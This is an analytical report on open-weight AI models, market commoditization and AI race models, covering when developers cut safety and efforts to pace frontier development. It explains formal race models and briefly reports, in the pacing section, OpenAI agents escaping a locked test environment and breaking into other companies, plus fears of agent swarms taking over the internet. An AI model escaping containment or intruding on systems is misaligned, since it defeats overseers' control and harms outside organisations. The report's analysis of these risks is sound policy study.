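The two causes are hard to separate completely. When a developer publishes a model, hosting companies compete to run it, which rewards whoever finds a cheaper way, so openness may have indirectly caused some of the fall in costs. The Chinese price war of 2024 is better evidence of competition lowering prices, because DeepSeek's rivals cut their prices much faster than their costs could have fallen. But they were responding to DeepSeek's low price, which DeepSeek could have charged for a closed model too.

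How much cheaper an open model is depends on which closed model it is compared with. On hacking tasks that both models could always solve, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven benchmarks. OpenAI was thus already selling older levels of ability at close to open-model prices. A customer who switches from a flagship model to V4 Pro saves a great deal, but could get much of that saving from a cheaper closed model.

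Prices for the best models have fallen less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or its successor, Opus 4.6, so customers got a better model for the same money. The best open models are not especially cheap either. In September, Mozilla put the price of the best one at 60% of the closed leader's, and its score on Artificial Analysis's main index three points lower.

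Open developers can also raise prices. On 16 August, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output, the first increase Mozilla recorded in an open model's list price. The House Homeland Security Committee sees such a shift towards making money as a phase in a deliberate Chinese plan to make other countries dependent, but a chip shortage or investors who want a return could produce the same behaviour. Other companies can host the published weights, though, so DeepSeek can't charge much more than they would without losing customers.

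### Who gets the work, and who gets the money?

Open models handle a large share of the work for customers who compare prices. OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies, attracts such customers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on it were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google that month as the company receiving the most requests on OpenRouter. But these figures leave out ChatGPT use and direct purchases from Anthropic.

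A model's share of use can also differ widely from its share of spending. Suppose a company runs 90% of its tasks on an open model at $0.28 each and 10% on a closed model at $12.50 each. The closed model then accounts for 83% of the company's spending on the two models.

Many companies divide their work between open and closed models. In a survey of software developers for Mozilla's report, half used both kinds, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning use in a finished product. Only 17% of respondents said poor performance was a challenge with open models, while 27% mentioned the cost of computing and 23% the difficulty of setting the models up. Computing costs and setup difficulty are obstacles to adopting a free product, and the economic models in an earlier section predict that such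 obstacles will protect the leader.

Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence that free models have not yet commoditized the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that it was running at more than $65 billion a year, and that nearly all of this had been added since the company released its programming tool Claude Code in May 2025. Open models were never more than about ten months behind in that period, even by estimates based on private tests. Anthropic might have earned more without them, but they didn't keep its revenue from growing.

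Commoditization is a claim about profit margins, however, and a company's revenue can grow even as competition forces it to accept less on each sale. A better test would be whether the leaders' margin on a particular model falls when an open model catches up with it. OpenAI's cheap small models suggest that it does, while the steady price of Opus suggests that margins on the newest models are safer.

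Buyers may keep paying for the best model when a slightly weaker one is much cheaper partly because small differences in reliability add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time, but at 97% per step, that falls to 54%. Mozilla calculated that the best open and closed models it compared could both handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours, only the closed model could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither could handle longer ones. Customers with tasks in the middle range therefore had no cheaper alternative.

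Benchmarks also miss some of what customers value. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their own work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. Fable 5 also led K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work that Mozilla cites. On the usual scale for such scores, that means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time.

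Interconnects describes a market in which the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leading developer that charges more for better models therefore has to keep improving them. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, the work it now charges most for would become cheap within months.

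## Does a smaller lead make developers cut corners on safety?

In the best-known model of an AI race, the leading developer takes less care when its lead is smaller and more when the prize for winning is smaller. A trailing developer that gives its AI model away may shrink both the lead and the prize. The effect on safety depends on which shrinks more, and on how much of the prize comes from selling AI rather than from military or political power.

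### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI works as intended. If that is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms every team.

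A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity covers commercial losses as well as hostility. Compared with succeeding itself, it is the value a team loses if a rival succeeds, divided by the value it loses in a disaster. If a company values its own success at 10, a rival's at 6 and a disaster at 0, *e* is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

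Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Its own AI would then succeed with a probability just below *s* − Δ, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the laggard. Staying behind is at least as good when

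(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The laggard never wins, but the threat of being undercut by it limits the leader's safety.

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the lead halves to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. But if commoditization halves the lead and also makes losing much less bad, so that *e* falls to 0.25, the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and the risk is only 20%. If *e* falls only to 0.5, the risk stays at 60%. Safety improves only if *e* falls by a larger proportion than the lead. Publishing a model doesn't shrink the lead at first, so a release that lowers *e* should help safety immediately, and the harm, if any, should come later.

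Releasing a free model can also raise *e*, since it can hurt the runner-up more than the leader. If the release cuts the value of success from 10 to 8 and the value of second place from 6 to 3, *e* rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

### When the better developer can lose

The formula implies, implausibly, that two exactly level rivals would take no precautions, however small the prize, because the slightest cut in safety would win the race for certain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same trade-off but adds luck, so a higher score only makes a team more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number *m*, called decisiveness. With *m* at 10, a team whose score is 0.1 above its rival's wins 73% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the original formula, Δ/*e*.

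Solving their equations with *m* at 10 gives the last column of this table.

| Lead | Enmity | Risk if the higher score always wins | Risk if luck matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 71% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% | 3% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 20% |

Adding luck to the model reduces the effect of the lead and increases that of the prize. If the lead halves from 0.4 to 0.2, enmity has to fall only to about 0.7 to keep the risk unchanged, compared with 0.5 in the original model. A smaller prize also reduces the risk when rivals are evenly matched, which it never does without luck.

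How decisive a race is may depend on how well the racers understand the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident that a bomb was feasible. The United States sharply increased its spending and gave safety less weight. AI developers are in a similar position if they are confident that more computing power will produce a better model.

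Luck also changes the effect of knowing how strong a rival is. A team that learns it is far ahead can relax, but one that learns it is in a close race may cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues stressed the danger of learning that a race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, in a race with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if the race is very decisive. Their example of the danger of not knowing is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Open-weight releases make leaders less likely to misjudge a rival in this way, at least about the published model, because they can download and test it.

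In both models so far, only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, each team bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that teams then take fewer precautions. When enmity is 0.9 and teams don't know anyone's capability, they choose 45% less safety if the winner and loser have equal influence over the outcome. This matters for open-weight models because a trailing developer can release a dangerous one without winning the race.

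### When a laggard gambles

In the Armstrong model, a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe because the laggard doesn't gamble to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, questions this with a model of states that can deploy a dangerous technology before they know how to limit its risks. A laggard that isn't very capable, or isn't very hostile to the leader, won't risk deploying early unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will take that risk while it is behind, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

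A made-up example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, that losing harms it by *e*, and that a disaster harms it by 1. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so deploying is the better choice if *e* is above 0.2. A weaker laggard with only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of causing a disaster should deploy only if *e* is above about 0.67. Another developer's published weights could therefore improve a weak developer's chances enough to make the risk worth taking. They could also help a developer that is already taking the risk to catch up, which would reduce its need to take it.

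Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, and *W*, the winner's advantage, is how much less the loser gets. *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. The model has four possible outcomes:

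- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Trust:** the countries are in an assurance game, so either both pause or both race.
- **Preemption:** the only stable outcome is for both to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that Preemption dominates when the countries are nearly level, because that is when cutting corners is most likely to change who wins. With a wide gap, the leader can pause and will probably still win. The laggard has little chance of winning if both pause, but it may be able to overtake if only the leader does.

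Their formulas also show that an exactly level race can be easier to stop than one with a small lead. With the values they use for a race in which the countries are fairly certain what winning requires, the laggard will match the leader's pause only if

*C* ≥ 5.2 × *W* × *P* − 1

where *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. With *W* at 1, a catastrophe must cost at least 1.6 when they are level, 2.8 when the lead is 0.1 and 3.6 when it is 0.2. (The scale of the lead is not the same as in the Armstrong model.) The next table sets *C* at 2.

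| Lead | Loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) | Loser gets half (*W* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

When the loser gets nothing, narrowing the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 makes things worse because the leader stops pausing. Closing the lead completely makes a joint pause possible, but evenly matched countries with *W* at 1 always race if *C* is below 1.6. A smaller winner's advantage helps in both rows where one country leads, which is consistent with the other models' results on the prize.

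Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a catastrophe will not restrain the racers if it would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it. Each side would then suffer the same harm whether it deployed first or waited, so Tan reasons that the harm does not affect its decision. Roussel and colleagues disagree because in their model one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, since the country that pauses may still win. Tan considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes that the other will speed ahead. Tan does agree that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first.

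### More competitors

Adding teams to the Armstrong model raises the risk if the teams know one another's capabilities, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the best team's average lead is a third of that maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1 and a maximum of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 83% to 92%.

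A third or fourth team has no effect in this model unless it moves into second place. Published weights mostly help developers behind the publisher, so under this model, publishing can increase the number of competitors without raising the risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) found a second reason why the number of developers matters, even when none is ahead. The paper models the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When there are more developers, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

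| Racing labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the figures for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the levels are assumptions. The direction of the effect also depends partly on how the model counts danger. In the table, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each additional lab adds danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

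Gan also describes a kind of openness that would end the race. If every lab immediately published each discovery about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Today's open-weight releases are very different because trailing developers publish while the leaders keep their best work private, so a leader can still gain by speeding up. Gan says real openness would fall short of the ideal because of private research, publication delays and access by foreign rivals.

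### Close rivals in other industries

In the 1980s, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled companies racing for a patent. In their model, the leader tries harder than the laggard, both try harder as the gap narrows, and a laggard far enough behind may give up. Extra effort by AI developers can reduce safety if they take the people and chips for it from safety work, but it isn't necessarily reckless.

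In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how competition affected innovation among British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating stronger competition. Innovation increased as competition went from weak to moderate, then decreased as competition became intense. They argue that competition pushes closely matched rivals to innovate to escape it, but discourages laggards, who can expect little profit even if they catch up.

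Commoditization may not calm a race, because it can give developers more reason to escape competition by pulling ahead. Suppose two equally advanced developers earn 4 each, and either would earn 6 by pulling ahead, a gain of 2. If a free model of the same quality then appears, their earnings fall to 0, but either could still earn 3 by pulling ahead of it, so the gain rises from 2 to 3. Commoditizing today's frontier can therefore strengthen the incentive to reach the next one, as long as developers can still afford to do so.

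The study is useful because it shows that lower profits don't always come with a weaker incentive to innovate. But patents don't measure safety, and British companies of that period didn't face shared catastrophic risks.

### The part of the prize that free models leave alone

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can be high because the racers are already bitter rivals or because the technology may give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. A free model doesn't change who a country's enemies are, and it makes losing less dangerous only if it is good enough to stop the winner from dominating the loser.

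*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If a free model improves both countries' capabilities, each still gains as much security from its next advance as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

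Suppose a race starts with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, of which 0.3 comes from commercial losses and 0.7 from military and political ones. Free models then remove the commercial part and halve the lead. In the earlier table, the risk rises from 60% to 71% if the higher score always wins and stays at 65% if luck matters, so even losing the entire commercial prize doesn't improve safety in either case. If the commercial part had been 0.75, the risk would have fallen to 20% in the first case and 3% in the second.

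How much commercial and national competition each matter probably depends on who is deciding. A company choosing how long to test a new chatbot may think mostly about customers, while a government choosing whether to let its companies slow down may think mostly about other governments. Commoditization is therefore more likely to ease the pressure on the company than on the government. But companies may not separate the two kinds of competition, since Amodei argues for keeping a lead on national security grounds while running a business that profits from one.

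*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to separate product income from the final prize. In its model, developers earn income in every round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. Careless developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is close and much larger than current income, carelessness becomes common under a wide range of conditions. If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, they win out unless the risk of a setback is above about 78%, even though everyone would do better being careful once it is above 33%. When the prize is distant and current income matters more, careful developers usually do better.

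A careless developer also loses a round's income if others find out. Free AI models could reduce that income without changing the final prize. The penalty for getting caught would then be smaller and the prize would matter more by comparison, so in this model, cheaper AI products could make developers less careful.

Reducing the final prize directly would avoid that problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model by having developers promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every developer values those causes as highly as its own profits, enmity halves, which would exactly offset a halving of the lead. But this assumes the winner can give away part of the prize, which is much harder with military power than with money.

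### What developers and players have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A few cases suggest that developers feel this pressure. Tan cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other developers in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made testing more efficient.

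Shorter testing doesn't prove that a model is less safe, since a developer can automate tests or learn which ones matter. It's also unclear from these cases how much of the pressure came from free models rather than closed ones, because OpenAI was competing with Google and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek.

Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, even though its best model had tied with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index the month before. The simple formula would have predicted almost no precautions in a tie. One delay is a small test, but it fits the version with luck better than the original. It also fits explanations outside both models, such as managers who fear a disaster more than their competitors do.

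Experiments can isolate the effect of the race itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

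Players often chose the unsafe move even when the risk of a setback could reach 90%, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. That is the opposite of how the laggard behaves in the Armstrong model, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). The setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, unlike an AI disaster that harms everyone.

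The opponent's last move predicted players' choices more reliably than the size of the lead did. Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe move when their opponent had just done so. If developers behave the same way, a close rival that is visibly careful may create less pressure to cut corners on safety than a more distant rival that is not.

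## Can the leading developers slow down with a free rival close behind?

A developer that slows down alone can delay development by about the length of its lead before a rival catches up. If it is four months ahead and stops development, a rival moving at the usual speed catches up in four months. If it continues at half speed, the rival needs eight months, but the leader does only four months' worth of development in that time. In both cases, the leader has about four months for safety work.

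In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited each other's ability to slow down more than free models did. They had tied for first place on Epoch AI's index in October, so either could have lost first place soon after slowing down. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier. But if the leading closed developers slowed down together, their closest rival would be the best developer outside the arrangement. The time they could gain would depend on how far behind that developer was.

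A free rival also means that a pause costs the leader money from the first day. Suppose the free model is four months behind, and customers value it at 8 and the leader's model at 10. The leader can then charge 2 above the running cost. If the leader stops improving its model and the free one gains 0.5 a month, this premium falls to 1 after two months and to zero after four.

The follower may not keep up its usual speed, though, because some of its progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose half of it does. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three-quarters, and the gap closes half as fast as it would if the follower kept its usual speed. A four-month lead then lasts 16 months, which lets the leader delay its progress by eight months before the follower catches up. This advantage fades as the follower runs out of things to copy. A leader can also hold back a finished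 model while it continues its research, in which case it loses sales but keeps its internal lead.

### When a leader should wait

This arithmetic assumes that the rival will keep going after it catches up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would both slow down without a government making them.

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant, λ. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance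 of disaster in the first year above the threshold is 39%.

When a firm races, its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α. When its rival races, the rival's progress makes that profit shrink at a smaller rate, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but without risk. A disaster rate of λ lowers a firm's expected profit as much as a drop of λ in its growth rate would. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together when

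λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Fudenberg and Koh prove that lasting pacing can be an equilibrium if this condition holds. If the condition fails, either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

All-out racing is an equilibrium when

λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α

To see why, consider a leader whose rival never slows down. By dropping from full speed to *g*, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids a risk of λ until the rival catches up. β doesn't matter here because the rival races in either case.

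With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, lasting pacing is impossible. If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, the firms could settle into either pacing or all-out racing. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* is 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

The pacing strategy requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The leader stays at the threshold while the follower keeps advancing. The follower has no reason to hold back, because risk depends only on the more capable firm and the follower's progress adds none. Once the two are level, racing would take the former follower past the threshold too and put its own profits at risk. It then has the same reason as the leader to be careful, so both firms pace.

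Whether the leader should wait depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster risk equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9 and a leader that is 0.1 ahead. If time is measured in years, racing at once is worth 0.3448 times the leader's current yearly profit. Waiting is worth 0.3396 times that profit if the rival then races, and their equations put it at about 0.370 times if the rival stops at the threshold. This is an assurance game, in which the leader should wait if it trusts its rival to stop.

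Even then, the leader in this example should wait only if its lead is below about 0.29, or three and a half months of racing. With a longer lead, it would give up growth for too long while waiting for its rival to reach the threshold. A smaller gap therefore makes pacing easier, the reverse of the Armstrong model, in which a wide lead lets the leader be safe.

How heavily the leader discounts future earnings also matters. The example uses a discount rate of 3 a year, which means the firm values a dollar earned a year from now at 5 cents today. At a rate of 1.5, the leader would wait if it had a lead of almost eight months. Shareholder pressure for quick results could therefore make a leader less willing to wait.

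Pacing may also be out of reach if safety has fallen too far behind. Two equally advanced firms that have already passed the threshold would have to pause completely while safety caught up, and would still face the risk during the pause. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about six and a half weeks. Some developers think the threshold is close. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

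The rates in these examples are far higher than most people's estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year. At that rate, firms that cared only about profit would pace only if racing added less than about one percentage point to their yearly profit growth. But in the model, a disaster is any event that permanently ends both firms' profits, which could include a government closing them down after an accident, so the relevant risk is higher than the risk of extinction. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took into account the harm to everyone else.

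### What a cheap frontier changes

β can account for free models, though Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss them. When customers pay mainly for a model's advantage over the best alternative, a rival's progress can reduce a firm's profit by almost as much as the firm's own progress increases it.

Suppose commoditization raises β from 1 to 1.8 and leaves α at 2. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.2 instead of 1, so they have little to lose by pacing together. The lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upper cutoff stays at 1 because getting ahead of a rival is as profitable as before. Commoditization makes pacing possible at much lower levels of risk but doesn't rule out racing.

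The next table shows results from the constant-risk version of the model for both cases, again with a discount rate of 3 a year. It also gives the longest lead at which a leader on the threshold would wait for its rival.

| Disaster rate per year | β = 1 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | Racing only | Either, if the lead is under 0.5 months |
| **0.6** | Either, if the lead is under 0.5 months | Either, if the lead is under 1.5 months |
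| **0.9** | Either, if the lead is under 3.5 months | Either, if the lead is under 3.9 months |
| **1.2** | Pacing, whatever the lead | Pacing, whatever the lead |

At the lowest of these rates, commoditization makes pacing possible only between firms that are almost level. At 0.9 it makes little difference.

Lower profits alone would not move the cutoffs in this model. If a free model halved both firms' profits at every level of capability, racing and pacing would both be worth half as much. Commoditization matters only if it changes how strongly profit depends on capability. If it made even a clear lead less valuable, α would fall too. With α at 1 and β at 0.9, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.5, and racing would become harder to sustain. But the steady price of Anthropic's Opus models suggests that customers still pay well for the newest abilities, so α has probably not fallen much.

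The most important omission is a third developer that gives its model away and never slows down. While it is below the threshold, it adds no danger, and the two leaders can still gain by pacing. Once it passes the threshold, their restraint no longer prevents the risk. In the constant-risk version, they then have no reason to hold back, because more progress raises their profits without raising the danger. Restraint that could otherwise last therefore ends after a limited time, which is eight months if the third developer starts four months behind and *g* is 0.5.

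That time could still be long if safety research needs only a small slowdown. If *g* is 0.9, the leaders can pace for 40 months before a developer four months behind reaches the threshold. Safety research keeps up throughout that period, and the total delay is still four months. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei making a similar point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He argued that slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make it much safer.

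In the model, a follower that draws level stops because it doesn't want to lose its future profits, but a real third developer might keep going. A company like Moonshot would also lose its future income in a disaster, but it has to show investors that it is keeping up, and overtaking the American leaders would be a very visible way to do that. It might also disagree with them about where the threshold lies, whereas the firms in the model all know exactly where it is.

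Publication causes another problem after the threshold, because people who have downloaded a dangerous model can go on modifying it while its developer pauses.

The basic model also assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. A delay in seeing it makes pacing harder to sustain, which is one argument for placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Development costs nothing in the basic model, so the model can't represent a leader that slows down because free AI models have left it short of money.

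### Conditional offers in June and July

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to accept the same conditions, as well as rules for when it started and ended and someone to judge disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations described this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

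Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front. If a slowdown simply let the least cautious developers catch up, it could leave everyone less safe. A trailing company that publishes everything it builds fits that description if it takes fewer precautions than the leaders, though Favaro and Clark didn't single out open-weight developers.

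Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours openness, responded with a simpler rule, quoted that month in Willison (2026). The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard didn't want a slowdown. He was accusing Anthropic of inconsistency for using its best model in its own research. His rule nonetheless resembles the strategy of the leader that waits for its rival. He argued that the frontier would by definition not advance, but that would be true only until a follower used the best model to build a better one. The rule would then have to restrain the follower instead.

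OpenAI did pause some of its work that summer despite competition, but only after a serious accident. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios.

A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stressed that the letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The signers called for an international effort and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

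Support was strongest at Anthropic. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, 9.8% of its employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division, DeepMind. The headcounts came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Senior people signed too, including Amodei and Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Meta still published the weights of a strong model less than three months later, though the letter hadn't asked anyone to stop publishing weights. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

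Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, but their endorsements didn't commit them to slowing down. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools for doing so alongside other labs and the open-source community. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The two companies differed more over free models. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, while Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison reported. Less copying would help a leader that wanted to slow down, because its followers would take longer to catch up, and it would also protect the leader's sales.

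### September's agreement and the objection about China

On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He said he wrote it partly because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He wanted companies to spend more time on safety without halting training.

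Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable. He estimates that American companies' lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. If so, using the whole lead to slow down would rarely gain more than a year, and Chinese developers would have caught up by the end of it. His plan therefore also depends on China slowing down, or on Chinese developers falling further behind.

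To make that happen, he wanted the US government to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted tighter limits on distillation and on access to model weights, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The same article noted that American politicians and people in Silicon Valley were already worried about how quickly Chinese start-ups were catching up. Many of those start-ups publish their models, so when the leaders argue about China, they are partly arguing about free models.

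The other leading developers quickly agreed with Amodei. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development*). He also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but he did not commit to a particular reduction in speed. ABC News reported that he saw no need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Musk replied only "Dario is right" and made no commitments (Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported the call.

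Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also saw a kind of prisoner's dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI, and called the stock market another obstacle. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell that week. OpenAI had just postponed its sale because of safety concerns, which may have eased the pressure on it for quick results.

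The US government's objection was about China. A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, Axios reported. President Trump also rejected the idea, calling the premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

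Bessent's objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a short delay. If American companies are six months ahead, they could slow down by six weeks and keep most of their lead. The objection also depends on Chinese developers continuing at the same speed, although some of their progress comes from copying American models. But it does hold for a long slowdown by American companies alone, because the best Chinese developers will eventually catch up if they never slow down. A published Chinese model would then spread the frontier's abilities everywhere.

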